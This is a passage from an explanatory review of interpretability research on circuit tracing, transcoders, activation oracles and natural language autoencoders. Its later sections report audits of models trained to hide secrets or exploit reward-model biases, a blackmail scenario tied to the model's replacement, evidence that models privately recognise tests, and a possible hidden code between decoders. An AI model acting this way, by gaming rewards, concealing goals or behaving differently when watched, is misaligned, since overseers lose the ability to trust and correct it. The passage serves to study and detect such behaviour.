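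On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already passed information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, much as a previous-token head does in the small models. The researchers steered against the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they affected the attention scores of the selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

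In the multiple-choice question, the attention heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. The researchers tested this explanation by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and connected only features in adjacent layers. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer exactly linear, and the estimates may hold only for the prompt in question, a problem that transcoders had solved.

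The method also explains only the attention score, not the final attention weight. Softmax sets each position's weight relative to the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the other words' scores. Researchers can inspect those lower scores, but they have to look for them by hand.

Other approaches start from the attention heads. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small set of directions through which tokens exchange the information that determines attention. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduce an interactive tool for studying individual heads.

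### Open tools and computing costs

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits without building all the tools themselves. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, then computes and prunes the graph. Computing the graph requires one backward pass per target node. Users can also group features and test them by intervention in the same program. The library has worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

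A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it explains, so the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them when needed. This lets it run on a single graphics processor (GPU), and it can trace small models on Google Colab, a browser-based computing service. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets users do the same kind of tracing without programming. Long prompts are still slow to trace because the number of active features grows with the length of the text.

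The library accepts both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train, and researchers can use existing sets such as those in Gemma Scope. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features has many more decoder weights, because each feature writes to many layers. But it needs fewer features to reach a given quality, and Ameisen and colleagues found it at least as good for the same amount of training compute.

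They estimated in 2025 that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. They estimated 3,844 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues released an open library for this training in March 2026. They trained about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's 1-billion-parameter model, using 300 million tokens of text. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. They compressed the model's stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, losing some precision.

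Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are much higher than the scores for the patent sentence, but the difference may come from the models and prompts rather than from better transcoders. *CLT-Forge* still freezes attention when it computes a graph.

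## What have traced circuits shown about how models compute?

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model handles one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. They built the graphs with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features. The graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The cases therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

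### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a 98% probability. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate a group of features about Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". Another edge runs directly from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin".

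Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. With the Dallas features inhibited, Haiku's top answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named state capitals, but the wrong ones. They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. They did the same with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

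| Features that replaced Texas | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt mentioned Dallas throughout, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers. The swap also shows that Haiku uses its representation of Texas. But it doesn't measure how much the memorised link normally contributes, because the researchers set the Texas features to −2 times their usual activation, which works against "Austin" instead of just removing support for it. Places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

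### Planning a rhyme

Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

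Given the line up to "starving", Haiku normally gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline raised "habit" to 95%. When the researchers replaced the features for the "it" sound with features for an "ee" sound, the most likely ending became "chimpanzee".

These results concern only the last word, so the researchers also tested whether the plan affects the words before it. They suppressed the "rabbit" features when the line had only reached "His hunger was", and Haiku continued with "a powerful habit", dropping the comparison with a starving animal. They also let it write the whole second line 500 times. Without intervention, 22% of the lines ended in "rabbit", 34% in "habit" and 34% in "it". When they suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", 73% ended in "green". Steering towards "green" had an effect only when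 applied at the newline token.

Haiku plans ahead in this example, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the others or the transcoder had missed it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, although one listed success ends in "hare". In the couplet, the interventions multiplied activations by 5 to 15. A plan injected at that strength could shape a line even if Haiku rarely plans on its own.

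### How large must a model be to plan?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that predicting a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but continuing that series takes no plan. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

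1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
2. **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model must predict "an", because the word after the article is "accountant". All five models did well when the right article was "a", the more common one, but the two smallest always predicted "a". Performance on "an" rose smoothly with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right.

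Transcoder graphs showed that features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the models worse on "an" examples they had got right, and multiplying them by five helped on ones they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a". Both interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in those models as nascent. When those models failed, they had far fewer planning features active.

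When the researchers froze all other features and repeated the interventions, the effects were much weaker. The planning features therefore work partly through other features, so the effect isn't only due to the "accountant" feature happening to point in a direction that favours "an". The researchers also found planning features in a second task, where a model must choose "is" over "are" before stating that 1 dog is left. A model is less likely to have stored that wording as a single unit, as it might have stored "an accountant". Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

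Couplets were much harder, and the largest model completed about 60% of 985 generated opening lines with a true rhyme. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of the second line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first and copy its rhyme sound. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the intended new rhyme at most about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

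To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either one, so the wording of the steered line had not made the rhyme easier to reach. A rhyme sound is compatible with many endings and may need little preparation, whereas Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words in their test on Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for particular words, such as one for "night" that is active before the phrase "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, more often in larger models.

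Models may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their training loss. In ordinary training, the text supplies the correct article, such as "an", even when the model failed to predict it, so poor planning adds little to the loss. Reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, may create more pressure to plan.

### One circuit in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had similar structures. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

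The researchers could change the operation, the word or the language independently:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Features for opposites replaced with features for synonyms | "little" in English, "minuscule" in French and a word for "tiny" in Chinese |
| Features for smallness replaced with features for heat | The word for "cold" in each language |
| Features for one language replaced with those for another | The word for "big" in the new language |

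The synonym and heat features came from English prompts and still worked in French and Chinese. This is strong evidence against a separate circuit for each language, though the synonym swap took effect only at about four times the features' normal activation. The graphs also miss a central step because the method keeps attention fixed, and the features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend.

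The researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations to see how general the sharing was. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. It was larger in Haiku than in the 18-layer research model, particularly between English and Chinese. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness often acted more directly on English words, while words in other languages depended more on language-specific features.

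Does this sharing depend on English dominating the training data? Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each transcoder feature f, they computed

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity in language l. A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, a feature active in only one scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.43.

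In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output, whatever share of the training data was English. A model trained with no English showed the same pattern, as did Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space is a property of the architecture. But their 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, so depth evidently matters. A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, though it may do a different job in each, so the researchers also examined attribution graphs. These showed clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers.

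In the last layers, a few features were active on more than half of all tokens in a given language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but getting the right word usually took further adjustments. Arabic performance lagged partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though the researchers had trained it on equal amounts of each language. The model used its first few layers to reassemble the fragments.

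### Counting characters along a curve

Some texts, such as old emails and court rulings, break every line at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model has to count characters, even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Haiku does this.

In one prompt, lines are limited to about 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for about 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 9 with its space, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes up only 4 with its space, and Haiku writes it on the same line.

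The graph suggested that Haiku works in three stages. It adds up token lengths to estimate its position in the line, compares that position with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room remains, and then compares the remaining room with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried patching and probing without a graph and made little progress. In hindsight, their probes had targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

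Ten features encode the position, each active over a range of counts. At "called", two were active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for 45 to 65. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe could predict the count very accurately (R² of 0.985), even though the counts lay along a curve.

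An attention head can easily compare the character count with the line width when both lie on a curve. As a simplified example, suppose the model places each count on a unit circle, with 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees, or 8 characters, lines the two vectors up, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. Rotating it by 40 degrees, or 20 characters, overshoots by 24 degrees and gives a dot product of cos 24° ≈ 0.91. The difference is small because nearby points on a gentle curve are similar. Haiku's curve bends more sharply through its six dimensions, which helps keep counts distinct without using a separate dimension for each. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left on the line.

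For the final comparison, Haiku represents the remaining room and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. On a chart with remaining room on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4). A straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

Two interventions support this account. Ablating the dimensions that encode the count greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the apparent position at the end of the "aluminum" prompt to a count c by computing

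a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. Doing this in just the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They also constructed "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the heads involved in counting.

The geometric description replaces many feature interactions with a few operations on curves. The researchers could find it because they knew which quantity to look for and could label every token with its true count. They expect finding such descriptions to be much harder for concepts without an obvious numerical scale. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also found features tuned to particular positions in a line, but automatically generated labels often did not describe their role. Model size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

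### From an image to a word

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They studied Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model in which a separate vision encoder converts each image into 256 tokens that the language model processes alongside the text. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP layers, using both text and images.

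When researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", it answered "Mars". They then suppressed visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated visual features they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer changed to match Earth. Visual and semantic features were on largely separate paths before about layer 20, and features that combine the two mostly appeared from there on. A visual path from the picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles, although the picture showed none.

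Another graph suggested why the model made a familiar error, answering "five" when asked how many fingers were in a picture of a six-fingered hand. Visual features for a hand led directly to features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six or for six objects. They suspect that the vision encoder failed to pass on information about the extra finger, or that the association between hands and five overwhelmed that information. A third possibility is that the model represented six, but their transcoders had no feature for it.

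Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, so the results may not carry over to the original model. The study is also largely qualitative, and people assembled its circuits by hand.

### Which findings recur?

Several of these models use parallel paths. Haiku has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin as well as an indirect path. It also adds two-digit numbers by estimating the size of the sum on one path and computing its last digit on another. Gemma's visual and semantic paths meet only in later layers.

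The best-supported finding is that models use intermediate concepts, because changing these concepts predictably altered the output in several kinds of task. They also occur in very different models. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step recall in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, which is far larger. There is evidence of features shared across languages in Haiku, Llama and the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained. The Qwen-3 models are another, odder example. When a Spanish sentence required "el" or "la" before a noun, their planning features responded to the noun's English equivalent, which has no grammatical gender. The models did less well on this task.

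The evidence that a model plans a whole line around its last word comes from one model, Haiku, and only from poems in which the researchers could find or inject a planned word. The findings on the detailed geometry of line lengths also come mainly from Haiku, and those on image circuits from one Gemma model. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning circuit in Qwen-3. A model that writes "an" to prepare for "accountant" may not plan rhymes in a comparable way.

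## Can activations be translated into words?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave researchers with thousands of features to label. Other methods try to translate an activation directly into words.

The simplest is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which a model normally uses only after its last layer, to the residual stream h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

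logits(ℓ) = W_U · LN(h(ℓ))

where LN is the model's final layer normalisation. For "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could list the top token after each layer and see where "Rome" takes the lead. Every layer adds to the same running total, so an unfinished total may already point towards the answer.

The logit lens often doesn't work in early layers. The unembedding matrix reads the directions that the last layers write to, and earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift. In one example, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer, trained to bring that layer's prediction close to the model's final one. The Jacobian lens, a related method from 2026,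 finds the direction for each token that makes the model more likely to say it. All three methods describe an activation with single tokens, and no single token can express an idea like "this user's first language is probably Russian".

### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, translates an activation into whole phrases by patching it into a second prompt, such as a request for a description, and letting the model continue. But the model was never trained with middle-layer activations in that position, and its answers are often poor. Barez and colleagues describe the next step, LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and known answers.

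Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predictions of up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

A question to the oracle has the form "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

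h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so one oracle can handle activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, where a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only question the model.

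At these scores, the oracles still missed most of the secret words. They also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often gave wrong answers as readily as right ones. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an independent test of the released Qwen3 oracles, found many answers too vague to disprove. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

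Even a correct answer from a verbaliser may not reveal much about the model. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so the verbaliser could reconstruct that text and answer from it, a shortcut called text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this by training a separate model to recover the input text from an activation, then asking an ordinary language model the same questions about the recovered text. If the ordinary model does as well as the verbaliser, correct answers to those questions aren't evidence that the verbaliser has found anything beyond the input.

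A better test is to ask for something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, took activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by a character's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the character's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle could therefore recover some information about the characters, but not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the method by drawing activations from several layers, using text the target model had generated, and choosing questions that text inversion can't answer. These changes modestly reduced hallucination and vagueness.

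### From activation to text and back

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and later they answer only what a researcher thinks to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that needs neither. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has to express the activation in a paragraph of English instead of a list of dictionary entries. Training repeats five steps:

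1. Run the target model on a text, take the activation h at one layer and one token, and scale it to length one.
2. Insert h in place of a word in a fixed prompt to the verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model. The verbaliser writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, another modified copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads the description, without access to h, and outputs a vector ĥ.
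4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and reward the verbaliser with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that descriptions with a smaller error become more likely.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through its choice of words. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and reinforced the ones that scored best.

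They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, FVE is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code. But the descriptions get their style, and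 perhaps some of their assumptions, from another model's guesses.

### What the descriptions helped find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.6. A grader read only the descriptions and tried to answer questions about the text or the model's behaviour. Scores on all five evaluations improved during training, some only a little. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, rose from 83% to 86% on classification questions. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show that the descriptions carry information but don't establish that researchers need an NLA to get it.

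Editing a description provides a causal test. In the "grab it" couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two vectors. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were odd.

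The auditing benchmark was a harder test. Its target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models score such recipes higher. An AI agent had to discover that the model's odd habits all came from exploiting these supposed biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

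The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that a real auditor might lack. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, produced descriptions that included individual habits but not the reward models behind them.

The most useful result in actual audits may have been the discovery of faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples can be checked directly, without trusting the NLA.

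### A suspicion the model did not state

Another audit finding is harder to confirm. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can look up whether the model "really" suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's reports changed when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. They then made three comparisons:

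- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. On the coding test, the model never stated a suspicion.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a vector from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
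- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting test questions to resemble real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

The model's activations therefore contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, even when its text doesn't mention the difference. It is less clear whether this information is a belief about being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way.

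The percentages are also useful only for comparisons, because sampling a different number of tokens would change them. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own written statements did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

### Good reconstruction from false text

Šekrst and Geld's main objection, which applies to every NLA, is that a description can identify an activation without being true, just as "the man with the martini" can pick out the right guest when his glass contains water. The reconstructor only needs enough information to approximate h.

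*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave three invented names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Such invented details are called confabulations. A wrong name may still help the reconstructor if it produces nearly the same activation as the right one.

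Lek and colleagues took the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, split them into separate claims, and had a language model check each claim against the source text.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
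| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

This standard is strict, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write might count as unsupported when the source text doesn't contain it yet. Even so, the rates are far too high for anyone to rely on a single sentence. The descriptions were still informative overall. A judge who saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

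The rate of false claims in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. Training might be expected to remove confabulations, since they found that deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor in one released NLA could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that isn't clearly better than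 guessing. The test also treated the NLA's original description as true, a generous assumption given the rates in the table.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes. They found that broad claims were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. They also recommend confirming a finding by another method before relying on it. They based this advice on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong more or less often.

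Other researchers are trying to change the training. Lek and colleagues note that reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the best single guess does not improve. Their Flow-NLA instead rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept most of the gain in information and limited the growth in confabulation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds direct supervision for factual accuracy.

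NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, and the NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. But the same NLA can serve several versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models.

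### The decoder is a different model

Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to explain its own activations, but a separate model, the verbaliser, does the explaining. It starts as a copy of the Claude that people talk to, and training then changes its weights. It describes an activation only after a researcher has extracted it and put it into the verbaliser's prompt. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) notes that the main model has no access to the outputs of such external decoders.

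If a verbaliser correctly reports that a model suspects it is being tested, the activation contains that information and a specially trained reader can extract it, but the original model may be unable to report it. Using a separate verbaliser can help an auditor, because its reward depends on reconstruction and it may describe something that the original model would conceal.

A verbaliser can also add information that isn't in the activation. In the auditing benchmark, the researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, which had already learned about the fictional Oxford study. When a description named the study, the verbaliser might have decoded the name from the activation, or it might have decoded a weaker hint and filled in the rest from its own weights. The description would help an auditor in either case, but it would show that the activation encoded the name only in the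 first.

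## How can one tell whether a feature or circuit explanation is right?

A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from a description that is mostly false. Feature labels and circuit diagrams carry a similar risk, because nobody has an answer key for a large language model. Researchers use five main kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What counts as a pass | What can still be wrong |
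|---|---|---|
| Plausible examples | The texts that activate a feature most strongly share a theme | People can find a theme in almost anything |
| Prediction | The description predicts activations on new text | The model may not use the feature |
| Intervention | Changing the feature or circuit changes the output as expected | Other explanations may predict the same change |
| Known mechanism | The method recovers something researchers already understand | The test model may be too simple or artificial |
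| Practical task | The method does better than simple alternatives | A true explanation may not be useful for the task |

Prediction scores also depend on how researchers average them. Suppose a dictionary has 90 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and 10 obscure ones, each active on one token in 10. An average over features makes the dictionary look 90% interpretable, yet over 99% of the activations on real text come from the obscure features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn about this problem and suggest weighting each feature by how often it is active.

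### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can confirm an explanation without ruling out its rivals. Take an invented network with two inputs, x and y, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is XOR, or "exclusive or". The network has four hidden units and computes

total = either − both + only x + only y

It outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| x, y | Either | Both | Only x | Only y | Total | Output |
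|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete "only x" and "only y", the totals become 0, 1, 1, 0 and every output is still correct. Deleting "either" and "both" instead gives the same totals. Each remaining pair is a perfectly faithful circuit, but the two pairs use different algorithms.

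Even a single circuit can have two interpretations that both fit every input. Suppose another XOR network has the neurons a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(2(x + y) − 1), and outputs 3a − 2b. With zero, one or two inputs on, a is 0, 1 or 2, b is 0, 1 or 3, and the output is 0, 1 or 0. Depending on the cut-off above which each neuron counts as on, a could detect "at least one" and b "both", or a could detect "both" and b "at least one".

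Patching can show whether a detects "at least one input on" or "both inputs on". If we run the network with one input on and then set a to 0, its value when neither input is on, the output drops from 1 to −2. This fits the "at least one" explanation. If a detected "both", it would already have been off, and the output should have stayed the same.

Such experiments don't always single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate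 steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer valid circuits than their size suggests. But nobody can check every circuit in a language model. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

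One response is that any explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But someone who asks whether Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas wants to know which computation the model performed. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't identify a single explanation.

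### Which methods do best on a common benchmark?

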